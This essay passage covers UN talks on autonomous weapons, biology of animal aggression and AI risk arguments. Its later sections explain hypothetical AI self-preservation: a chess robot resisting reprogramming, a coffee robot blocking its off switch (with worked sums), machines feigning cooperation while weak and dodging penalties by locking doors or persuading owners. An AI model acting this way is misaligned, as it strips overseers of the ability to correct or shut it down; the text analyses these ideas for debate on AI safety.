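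Musk, Hassabis and Hassabis's DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also signed this letter, according to Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. Hawking had no robotics or AI company, and the announcement again does not name Gates. News reports generally described the letter as a call for a ban, but Fortune (2017) noted that the word "ban" came from the accompanying press release and that the letter was more cautious. The founders asked governments to find a way to protect people from the weapons, without specifying how.

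### The case for new rules, and the replies

Besides warning of an arms race, supporters of new rules make a legal argument and a moral one. The legal argument starts from the existing law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, doubts that people can reliably meet these duties with a weapon whose effects they cannot predict or limit. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for a wrongful death when the operator did not choose the victim and the programmer did not know where the weapon would be used.

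The moral argument would apply even to a weapon that always complied with the law. In 2023, when a UN committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons, Egypt's representative said that no algorithm should be in full control of a decision to kill. Speakers in the debate argued that a machine might work out what is legal, but not what is ethical (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*).

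Few of the main proposals would ban every autonomous weapon. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both want to prohibit those that target people or that people cannot adequately predict or control, and to restrict the rest. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal under such rules.

The United States and Russia, among others, have replied that existing law is enough. The law of war does cover autonomous weapons, as it covers every weapon. But it also covered mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and governments still agreed specific protocols on them, because a general duty to be careful lets each army decide for itself what counts as careful enough.

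Some roboticists reply that machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued for years that a robot could eventually follow the law of war better than a frightened or vengeful human. He reasons that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it has not clearly identified a target. Critics of the takeover scenario also say that machines have no survival instinct, which Arkin considers a military advantage.

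Arkin may be right about what is possible. But the army that owns the robot sets the level of certainty required before it shoots, and an army that is losing may lower that level. Even with a lower error rate, more civilians could die in total if cheap weapons led to many more attacks. Armed forces publish too little about their systems for outsiders to check whether any system meets the standard he describes.

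The objection that nobody could verify a ban is harder to answer. Inspectors can count missiles, but autonomy may be only a matter of software. A drone that waits for a pilot's order can look the same as one that does not, and an army could switch between the two modes with an update. Supporters point out that the ban on blinding lasers has held reasonably well without inspections. However, armies had little use for those lasers, whereas a drone that keeps operating after the enemy jams its radio link is very useful to them. Countries also sometimes abandon bans when they face a serious threat. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty against landmines because they fear Russia.

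Even an unverifiable ban would discourage companies from selling the weapons openly and give prosecutors a clear rule to apply after an atrocity. But it would not assure a government that its enemy was complying, which is what matters most to a government that feels threatened.

### Thirteen years of talks

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

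A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to member states. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text, which defines these weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. An earlier draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase that governments with very different weapons could all accept. The ICRC (2026) thought the report captured much of the experts' discussion but left out several critical elements. The experts also left open whether the eventual rules would be binding. By the end of the session, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

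No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where votes are much more lopsided. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it (United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*). A year later the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)).

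In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five for a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, a stage before the full Assembly. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Israel had joined Belarus, North Korea and Russia in opposing it. Support has barely changed since 2024, but the opponents now include more of the countries that make advanced weapons. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a large majority cannot make up for the absence of these countries.

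The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference to decide what should follow the experts' report. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats argued for hours over a few words, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

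In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the member states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, but not to "negotiate" one. He says they dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. Russia also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the conference met informally all week and never carried out the review of the convention for which it was named.

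Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, since the experts may recommend one (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that the states have agreed to draft something for the first time. But Russia and the United States can each still veto the result in 2028, and the agreement gives neither of them a new reason not to.

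Supporters could instead write a treaty elsewhere, without the states that object. Governments did this for cluster munitions in the Oslo Process, which produced a treaty in 2008 that neither the United States nor Russia has joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much clearer than anything the convention is likely to produce and might make the weapons less respectable, but it would not bind some of the states most likely to use them.

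### What is known about use in war

It is unclear how often armies have used autonomous weapons. The ICRC states in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that they are "already a reality" and spreading fast. Activists were more cautious in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), saying that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones but that there had been no widespread rollout.

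Drones are killing many people. Deen quotes the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying they account for most of the year's casualties in Ukraine, and cites UN reports that drone attacks in Sudan killed at least 19 people in one weekend, 10 of them children. But these figures do not separate drones that chose their own targets from those that a pilot steered. Reports about autonomous weapons often cite such attacks, which makes autonomous killing look better documented than it is.

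In the best-known official account, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drone's users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that the drone had selected its own target in any particular strike.

Better reporting may not settle such cases. A drone that picks its own target can leave the same wreckage as one with a pilot, and the attacker controls the software and records that would show whether a person made the decision. As Anews notes, public information often does not show how far people were involved in a given attack. Inspectors enforcing any future ban would have the same problem.

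### Human control and safety

Autonomous weapons can be dangerous even when they obey their owners. Armies keep the designs that kill reliably and abandon those that don't, so people decide which machines to reproduce, as they do with domesticated animals. The machines become more lethal because that is what the buyers want. Such a weapon may never do anything its owner did not intend and still threaten the people it is aimed at. An obedient superintelligence would likewise be only as safe for everyone else as the intentions of whoever commanded it, though arguments about superintelligence often treat human control as the goal, as if it would be enough to keep people safe.

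## The argument from biology about intelligence and aggression

The people who deploy an autonomous weapon give it its purpose. A machine that turned on people of its own accord would need some other motive, and those who use the evolutionary analogy find one by assuming that aggression comes with intelligence. We can check that assumption because biologists have studied for decades why animals fight and how often they kill one another. Their findings mostly support the critics of the analogy, who hold that intelligence and aggression are separate. But the critics overstate some of the biology, and even where they are right about animals, it does not follow that intelligent machines will be safe.

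### Why animals fight

Natural selection sometimes favours violence. When a group of male lions takes over a pride, they often kill the previous males' young cubs. A lioness becomes fertile again sooner if she has no cubs to nurse, so the new males can father their own cubs earlier. *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion*, a review of such behaviour, reports that infanticide is common in mammals where a few males do most of the breeding but soon lose their position. Researchers have also documented it in fish and insects, so infanticide does not require much intelligence.

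Fighting is also dangerous, since an animal that attacks every rival will sooner or later get hurt. Whether an animal benefits from fighting depends partly on how its rivals behave. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed this problem with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The best-known model from their work is the Hawk-Dove game, in which Hawk and Dove are two ways of behaving within a single species. When two animals want the same thing, such as a piece of food, a Hawk always fights for it, while a Dove backs down from a Hawk and shares with another Dove.

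Carr (2025), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives an example in which the prize is worth V = 2 and losing a fight costs C = 10. Both numbers are in units of fitness, roughly the number of offspring an animal gains or loses. The game has four possible payoffs:

| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk receives | (V − C)/2 = −4 | V = 2 |
| Dove receives | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 10, for an average of −4. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole prize and the Dove gets nothing but is unhurt. When two Doves meet, each gets half the prize.

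Now suppose that a proportion p of the population are Hawks and that animals meet at random. The average payoffs are:

- Hawk: −4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 6p
- Dove: 0p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − p

These are equal when 2 − 6p = 1 − p, so p = 1/5, or 20 per cent. In general, p = V/C, as long as C, the harm from an injury, is greater than V, the value of the prize. If C is less than V, Hawks do better whatever the others do, and everyone ends up a Hawk.

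The population also returns to 20 per cent Hawks if something disturbs it. When only 10 per cent are Hawks, a Hawk averages 1.4 and a Dove 0.9, so Hawks leave more offspring and become more common. When half are Hawks, they hurt each other so often that a Hawk averages −1 and a Dove 0.5, and Hawks become rarer. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once every member of a population has adopted it, no mutant with a different strategy can do better. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) give this definition in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* and conclude that the stable strategy in contests between equals is likely to be a mixture. Here, the mixture could mean that one animal in five always fights, or that every animal fights one time in five.

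With 20 per cent Hawks, only 4 per cent of meetings are between two Hawks, so serious fights are rare. Carr uses this to explain why most contests within a species are displays rather than fights to the death. Real animals have more than two options. In the original 1973 model, the stable strategy was to stick to display but fight back if attacked.

The resulting mix, with 20 per cent Hawks, is worse for the species than a population of Doves, because every animal averages 0.8 instead of 1. But a population of Doves can't last, because the first Hawk to appear in it gets 2. Zador and LeCun make a small mistake about this in Scientific American when they write that natural intelligence emerged because it helped the "survival and propagation of the species". Selection works mainly through the success of individuals and their genes, so it can produce fighting that leaves the average animal worse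 off.

The calculation doesn't depend on how intelligent the animals are. The model could describe beetles or chimpanzees, and the share of Hawks would change only if the prize or the harm from injury did. Field data fit this reasonably well. *Rates of agonism among female primates* (Wheeler, Scarry and Koenig, 2013) compared aggression between females in 23 primate species. The researchers found no more aggression in species that live on fruit, although biologists had long expected it. Females were more aggressive in larger groups and in species that spend more time on the ground. The researchers concluded that aggression depends on how many competitors are nearby and how easy or risky it is to fight them.

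### Killing across the mammals

If intelligence made animals violent, the most intelligent mammals should kill each other most. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) is the largest comparison, covering 1,024 mammal species. It reports the percentage of each species' recorded deaths that were caused by members of the same species.

They found such killing in almost 40 per cent of the species, and think the true figure is probably higher because many species are poorly studied. It accounted for about 0.3 per cent of deaths in an average mammal species. In meerkats, which are small mongooses, the figure was more than 19 per cent, the highest in a chart reproduced by Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016). Gómez said in Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence* that he had not expected such high levels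 in rhinos, ground squirrels, marmots and horses. Killing was uncommon among whales, the group that includes dolphins, although some have very large brains. However, observers have seen a female killer whale help her adult son kill an unrelated calf.

These examples count against a simple link between intelligence and violence, but they don't rule one out. Gómez and colleagues did not measure intelligence. Killings at sea are harder to observe than killings in a meerkat burrow, so whales may look more peaceful than they are. Primates, which are intelligent on the whole, are among the more violent groups.

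The researchers tested two other traits and found more killing in species that live in groups and in species that defend territories. Humans do both. The team predicted from our position in the mammal family tree that other humans should cause about 2 per cent of human deaths, nearly seven times the mammal average. They estimated 2.3 per cent for the ancestors of primates and 1.8 per cent for the ancestral ape. So our ancestors were probably fairly violent long before they had human intelligence.

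Rates of human violence have also varied over time. Violence in prehistoric groups was close to the predicted 2 per cent. It was higher in most later periods, then fell sharply in modern times, and is now below the prediction in societies with a state. The figures for the distant past are uncertain, because archaeologists have to infer violence from skeletons and many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. But human intelligence can't have changed enough over these few thousand years to explain such large changes in violence. Gómez and colleagues associate them with changes in political organisation, such as states reserving the use of force for themselves.

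Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, object that the 2016 study combined very different acts into a single percentage by adding together infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults. They looked at these separately in 100 kinds of group-living primate, including humans. Infanticide occurred in 65 per cent, the killing of adults from other groups in 22 per cent, and the killing of adults within the group in 19 per cent. Species that often have minor fights were no more likely to kill. There is therefore no single trait of "aggression" that intelligence could raise or lower.

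The evolutionary analogy is about dominance, but these studies mostly measure killing. An animal can dominate others for years through threats, without killing any of them. Although deaths are easier to compare between species, they are an imperfect guide to which animals seek dominance.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives and do about equally well on many tests of intelligence. Chimpanzees have a reputation for being warlike, and bonobos for being peaceful. If those reputations are accurate, two apes of similar intelligence have very different temperaments, as the critics would predict.

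Recent research supports only part of the reputation. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared aggression among 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 zoo groups. It found no difference between the species in total aggression or in aggression involving physical contact, though the statistical evidence for equality was only weak to moderate. The species differed most clearly in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive, and female bonobos attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did. Studies in the wild have had conflicting results. One found about three times as much aggression among male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, as among male chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania. Another,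 at different sites, found more contact aggression among the chimpanzees.

The difference in killing is much clearer. Chimpanzees raid neighbouring communities and sometimes kill adults and infants. Zoo groups have no neighbours to raid, so the zoo study could not have detected this. Researchers have watched wild bonobos for decades without finding clear evidence of similar attacks. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case to an exception. In August 2024, four female bonobos and a male attacked a mother from another community. Members of the attackers' community then carried off her 52-day-old daughter, who died the next day. The researchers think the death was a by-product of the attack, because nobody saw the attackers target the infant and the last female to carry her looked after her. They caution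 that this was a single case.

Rates of killing vary a great deal among chimpanzee communities. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* gives a rate of 1.38 killings of outsiders a year for the Ngogo community and 0.8 for a community in Loango National Park in Gabon, and other long-studied communities have lower rates. Communities with more males and denser populations tend to kill more. But killings in the Taï forest stayed rare even when its chimpanzees lived in larger and denser communities, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*. That review suggests that a plentiful and predictable food supply may also matter. It lets chimpanzees travel in bigger parties, so rivals meet on more equal terms and an attack is riskier, which in the Hawk-Dove game means a greater loss from fighting.

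### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had descended from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation rather than dominance. They write that female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy and that female orangutans do not seek dominance. They acknowledge that the males of both species fight over access to females.

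The males are the best part of the example, because male and female elephants presumably have much the same intelligence but compete very differently, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference. But the example is selective as evidence that intelligent animals are peaceful. Older female African savanna elephants generally outrank younger ones, and a matriarch often leads the family. Gareta García and colleagues list orangutans among the primates with reported infanticide. Choosing chimpanzees and chacma baboons as examples instead could give the opposite impression.

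Zador and LeCun conclude that the desire for dominance is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence". Pinker likewise attributes human despots and serial killers to "testosterone-sensitive circuits". Neither essay gives figures. Majolo and colleagues found that among primates, males kill infants in 61 per cent of the species studied and females in 16 per cent, while males kill adults of other groups in 22 per cent and females in 9 per cent. But males and females differ in much besides testosterone, including size, strength and how much they can gain by removing a rival.

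Direct studies in humans find a weaker link between testosterone and aggression than the hormone's reputation suggests. Analyses that pool many studies usually find a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.15, which means that testosterone accounts for at most about 2 per cent of the variation in aggression. Causation also runs in both directions, because competing with a rival can raise testosterone. Testosterone may be more strongly linked to seeking status than to violence, but the link with status depends heavily on the situation.

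Pinker also finds it telling that technology prophets rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. But female mammals can also be aggressive. Dominant female meerkats often kill the pups of their subordinates, and female bonobos form coalitions to keep males subordinate. Evolution has produced aggression in both sexes and through more than one mechanism. A machine's lack of testosterone is therefore only slightly reassuring, because a system might come to compete without hormones.

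### Where intelligence does make a difference

The critics' argument is weaker when they treat intelligence as unrelated to aggression. Cowl and Shultz (2017), in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, used data from 45 populations of 23 species and found more conflict in groups of larger-brained primates. Chacma baboon groups had the most, with up to 2.9 conflicts an hour, according to the University of Manchester's *Bigger brains help social primates to make up after a fight*.

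This result probably reflects group size, not the link between intelligence and aggression that the critics deny. Larger-brained primates tend to live in larger groups, which contain many more pairs of animals that could quarrel. Ten animals make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Cowl and Shultz found no association between brain size and conflict per pair, and any given pair fought less in larger groups. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) examined how often males team up to fight in 38 species and also found no association with cognitive ability.

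A more serious problem for the critics is that intelligence can make killing less dangerous for the attacker. A healthy adult will fight back. Majolo and colleagues point out that attackers therefore benefit from cooperating, planning where to attack and bringing enough allies to outnumber the victim. They think most non-human primates, except perhaps chimpanzees, rarely plan in this way and kill adults mainly when they happen to find one alone. If planning reduced the harm from a fight in the Hawk-Dove example from 10 to 4, the stable share of Hawks would rise from 20 to 50 per cent without any animal becoming angrier.

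Human evolution may have involved both effects at once. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* argues that selection against reactive, or hot-tempered, aggression intensified in our ancestors from shortly before 300,000 years ago. It proposes that this happened partly because people became able to kill a domineering male safely by conspiring against him, which made a violent temper a liability. If so, intelligence made our ancestors calmer in everyday life and better at planned killing. The theory is hard to test, but fox-breeding experiments, covered later, confirm that selection can change an animal's temperament quickly.

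The critics are right that intelligence does not create a desire to fight, any more than horns do, to use Zador and LeCun's comparison. But an animal with horns can win fights that it would otherwise avoid. Similarly, a very intelligent machine could enter conflicts that a weaker one would have to avoid, if it had some reason to.

### What the critics conclude

The critics argue first from biology, then use claims about engineering to explain why they expect AI to be safe.

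Zador and LeCun argue that because intelligence and survival are separate in AI, intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They mention the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The law is an odd choice for reassurance, since many of Asimov's stories are about how such laws go wrong.

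LeCun made the argument again in a widely read social media post in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He wrote that people would remain the "apex species" after machines became more intelligent than them, because the apex species sets the agenda. In his view, some humans want to dominate because we evolved in groups with hierarchies, as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves did. Orangutans are also intelligent, but he thinks they lack this drive because they are not social. He compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often more intelligent than the politician but mostly don't want the job.

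The finding that social mammals kill more than solitary ones gives LeCun some support. But clever staff obey their employers for reasons that might not apply to a machine. They need their salaries, they can go to prison, and they usually share many of their employer's aims. Some staff also try to take over. LeCun's answer is a prediction that engineers will design AI to be like the staff who don't.

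LeCun also doubts that language models, today's main AI technology, will lead to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 he called them "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He favours other designs, in which engineers would build in fixed objectives and safety limits. If he is right, current models may never become dangerous in the way Hawking feared. But his assurance about obedient machines then rests on unproven designs, and is little guide to how a very capable language model would behave.

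The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby was more cautious. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he agreed that we project "primate dominance dramas" onto machines because of the problems our ancestors faced. He described animals as motivated intelligences that can take action. He said the AI systems of the time were not, because their motives were trivial and unconnected to any general picture of the world, and they could do only a few things, such as run a refinery or switch a furnace on and off. He thought it "would be insane" to turn them into beings full of desires and able to act on them. In his view, the foreseeable danger came from dominance-seeking people armed with better technology.

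Tooby's reassurance was therefore conditional, and one of its conditions no longer holds. Developers now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. People still disagree about whether these agents have motives in Tooby's sense, but they can act. Tooby also claimed that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists, because a program that makes a system clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. Language models are still uneven, but a single model can now write software, summarise a contract and solve difficult mathematics problems, which is much more than he seems to have expected from one system.

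### Pinker's forecast

Pinker gave two reasons for not worrying that a machine might pursue one goal, such as acquiring energy, at the expense of human safety. He argued that engineers would use common sense and build in safeguards, as they do for table saws and food processors. He also argued that they would have plenty of time, because human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been" and progress was "hype-defyingly slow". He doubted, too, that anyone would ever have enough economic reason to duplicate all of human intelligence.

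AI has progressed faster than the forecast of slow progress suggested. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a smaller, corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A mathematics test does not measure every human ability, and people can still disagree about how far away human-level AI is. Several companies openly say they are trying to build machines that match or exceed human intelligence.

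Pinker's claim that being smart is different from wanting something is as true of a fast-improving system as of a slow one. But rapid improvement weakens his case for safety, which assumed that people would learn from each version before building a much more powerful one. The comparison with table saws also has a problem, because a saw does not get better at avoiding its guard as it gets better at cutting wood. Pinker argues that an intelligent machine would have no reason to disable its safeguards because it would lack an evolved wish for power. A machine might still disable a safeguard that stood in the way of its task.

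### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals in the orthogonality thesis, described earlier. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis shows how intelligent a system is and the other shows what it wants, a system could be at nearly any point on the graph. Exceptions include a very simple system, which couldn't represent a complicated goal, and a system that wanted above all to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

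The critics and Bostrom thus start from nearly the same premise and reach opposite conclusions. The critics' reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence does not supply goals.
2. Machines did not evolve, so they have no inherited goals.
3. Therefore, machines will have whatever goals people give them.
4. People will give them harmless goals.
5. Therefore, intelligent machines will be safe.

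Bostrom accepts the first step and does not dispute the second. But if intelligence does not bring a desire for power, it does not bring kindness or respect for human life either. The separation of intelligence from goals therefore shows that hostility is not inevitable, but not that the machines will be safe. Their goals will depend on how people build them, and Bostrom expects human values to be hard to build in. The dispute is therefore about the third and fourth steps, and animals provide almost no evidence about either.

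Some philosophers reject the thesis itself because they believe that there are objective moral truths and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them and be moved to act on them. Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence largely avoids this objection. A machine could be extremely good at prediction and planning and either fail to grasp moral truths or grasp them without being moved to act on them. The second possibility is believable because many clever people knowingly do wrong. The objection might hold for some richer kind of wisdom, but a machine could be dangerous without it.

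A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Developers train models on human writing and reward helpful behaviour rather than choosing goals at random, which could make decent goals much more common than the thesis alone suggests. The objection is fair, but Bostrom needs only the claim about possibility to answer the critics, because they infer safety from the separation itself. The thesis leaves open whether training reliably produces decent goals.

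### The gorilla problem

The critics mostly argue against the idea of a machine that wants to dominate. Stuart Russell, who debated LeCun on Facebook in 2019, thinks people could lose control even to a machine that has no such desire. He calls this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans became much more intelligent, and gorillas now have essentially no say in their own future.

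Farming, mining and hunting have brought gorillas close to extinction in many places, though very few people hate them. Farmers clear forest because they need land, miners dig for metals that go into electronics, and hunters sell meat. Just over 1,000 mountain gorillas remain. Their numbers have grown because governments and charities pay guards and vets to protect them, and the gorillas could do nothing if that money ran out.

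The gorilla comparison goes further than Hawking's anthill, where the ants drown because of someone else's project. Mountain gorillas are doing fairly well, but they have still lost control of what happens to them. A superintelligence that treated people kindly could leave us in the same position. LeCun defines the apex species as the one that sets the agenda, and humans set the agenda for gorillas without intending to rule them, simply by pursuing their own plans with far greater ability.

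The comparison is limited because people help choose a machine's goals, whereas gorillas, like the ants, had no part in choosing ours. Humans also compete with gorillas because our bodies need food and because evolution made us want comfort, status and children. These motives are not malicious, but they are evolved, and the critics can fairly reply that a machine would have none of them. The gorilla problem would apply to machines only if they had some other reason to want the land, energy and materials that people depend on.

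## The argument that any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself

A machine with no evolved motives could still compete with people for land, energy and materials if those things helped it with whatever task it had. This is the argument for instrumental convergence, which Omohundro set out in 2008, Bostrom generalised in 2012 and Hawking relied on in his answer to the biologist. The argument does not rely on any premise about animals, so critics have had to find new objections, mainly that engineers can easily remove the incentive or that it is too weak to predict what a machine will do.

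### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He gave a shorter version at a conference in Memphis that March, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, published the transcript. He counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however its makers built it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

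1. A powerful enough system can change its own software. A better algorithm helps with everything the system does afterwards, so almost any goal gives it reason to improve itself.
2. A careless change could alter the goal. The system therefore has reason to study its own design and to make its goals explicit before it changes anything.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever. The system therefore has reason to become consistent, like the rational agent of economic theory, which gives each outcome a score (its utility) and chooses the action with the highest score on average.
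4. For almost any goal, the average score is higher if the system stays in operation, keeps the same goal and has more computing power, energy and money.

Omohundro's chess robot would resist a programmer who wanted it to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Money for chess books and tutors would also help it, and *Rational agents have universal drives* lists robbing banks as one way it might get the money.

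Evolution appears in the talk only as a comparison. Competitors exploit irrational behaviour in markets and in nature, which pushes firms and animals towards consistency. A machine that can inspect its own design could remove a weakness before a competitor found it. Omohundro later wrote that the same drives apply to companies, committees and bacteria, and "are not restricted to systems that have evolved".

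The third step is the most doubtful. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who would exploit them. But self-protection doesn't depend on perfect consistency. The system only needs a goal it hasn't reached, enough understanding to see that it can't reach the goal while switched off, and some way of staying on.

Omohundro was also less pessimistic than his example of a murderous chess robot suggests. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and proposed counteracting it with cooperative goals and laws. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that designing suitable goals was extremely hard, though simple proposals tended to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (Omohundro, 2015) rejected the fear that powerful systems would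 be impossible to control. He correctly reasoned that even a computer the size of the universe could not guess a sufficiently long cryptographic key. But attackers usually get in through badly written software or careless users instead, and he conceded that existing computer systems were "woefully inadequate".

### Bostrom's general version

Bostrom turned the argument into a thesis about intelligent agents in general. Some instrumental goals, he wrote, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

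- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists in the future can usually do more for a goal that lies in the future.
- Goal preservation. An agent whose final goal changes will stop working towards the present one.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions.
- Better technology. More efficient methods produce more of whatever the agent is trying to produce.
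- Resources. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. A machine would protect itself for the same kind of reason that people file tax returns, which is to avoid trouble that could interfere with their other goals.

He also gives exceptions. A program that knows an identical copy will carry on its work may have no reason to prevent its own deletion. An agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals may find that acquiring more resources is not worth the effort. He expects unlimited acquisition mainly from a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious opponents.

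Bostrom also warns that a machine might cooperate with people only as long as this helps it towards its goal. Its good conduct while it was weak would then be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's version is the best known. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and observes that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. We can write the robot's choice as a sum, using illustrative figures.

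Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Suppose it can also block the switch, but doing so reduces its reward by c, for example because it takes time. If it blocks the switch, it always delivers the coffee and gets 1 − c. Blocking the switch is therefore better whenever c is less than 0.01.

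The robot in this example has only one reason to block the switch, which is that it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off. It doesn't fear death, and nobody gave it a survival instinct. If a second robot were certain to deliver the coffee whenever the first one failed, and the reward depended only on the coffee arriving, the first robot would no longer have a reason to block the switch, as in Bostrom's case of the identical copy.

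The result also depends on the other terms in the sum. Zador objects that people might retaliate against a robot that attacked them, and LeCun objects that engineers would include a penalty for bad behaviour. The table sets c at 0.002 and adds each objection separately, assuming that a robot that suffers retaliation never delivers the coffee.

| Situation | Leaves the switch alone | Blocks the switch |
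|---|---|---|
| No retaliation and no penalty | 0.99 | 1 − 0.002 = 0.998 |
| 2 per cent chance of retaliation | 0.99 | 0.98 − 0.002 = 0.978 |
| Penalty of 0.05 for blocking the switch | 0.99 | 1 − 0.002 − 0.05 = 0.948 |

Either objection reverses the result. If the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even when blocking it has no other drawback.

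But neither objection works for every robot. Retaliation deters a robot that people can defeat, but a superintelligence might be able to make successful retaliation very unlikely. A penalty has to be larger than what the robot would gain by blocking the switch. If the robot's task were worth 100 instead of 1, leaving the switch alone would be worth 99 and blocking it 99.948, so the penalty of 0.05 would no longer be enough.

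An engineer could choose an enormous penalty, but it would then be hard to define what the penalty applies to. A robot with a large penalty for touching the switch might still lock the door to the room, or persuade its owner to go home early. The calculation shows that safeguards can work, but not that it is easy to write one that covers everything a clever machine might try.

### The debate of September 2019

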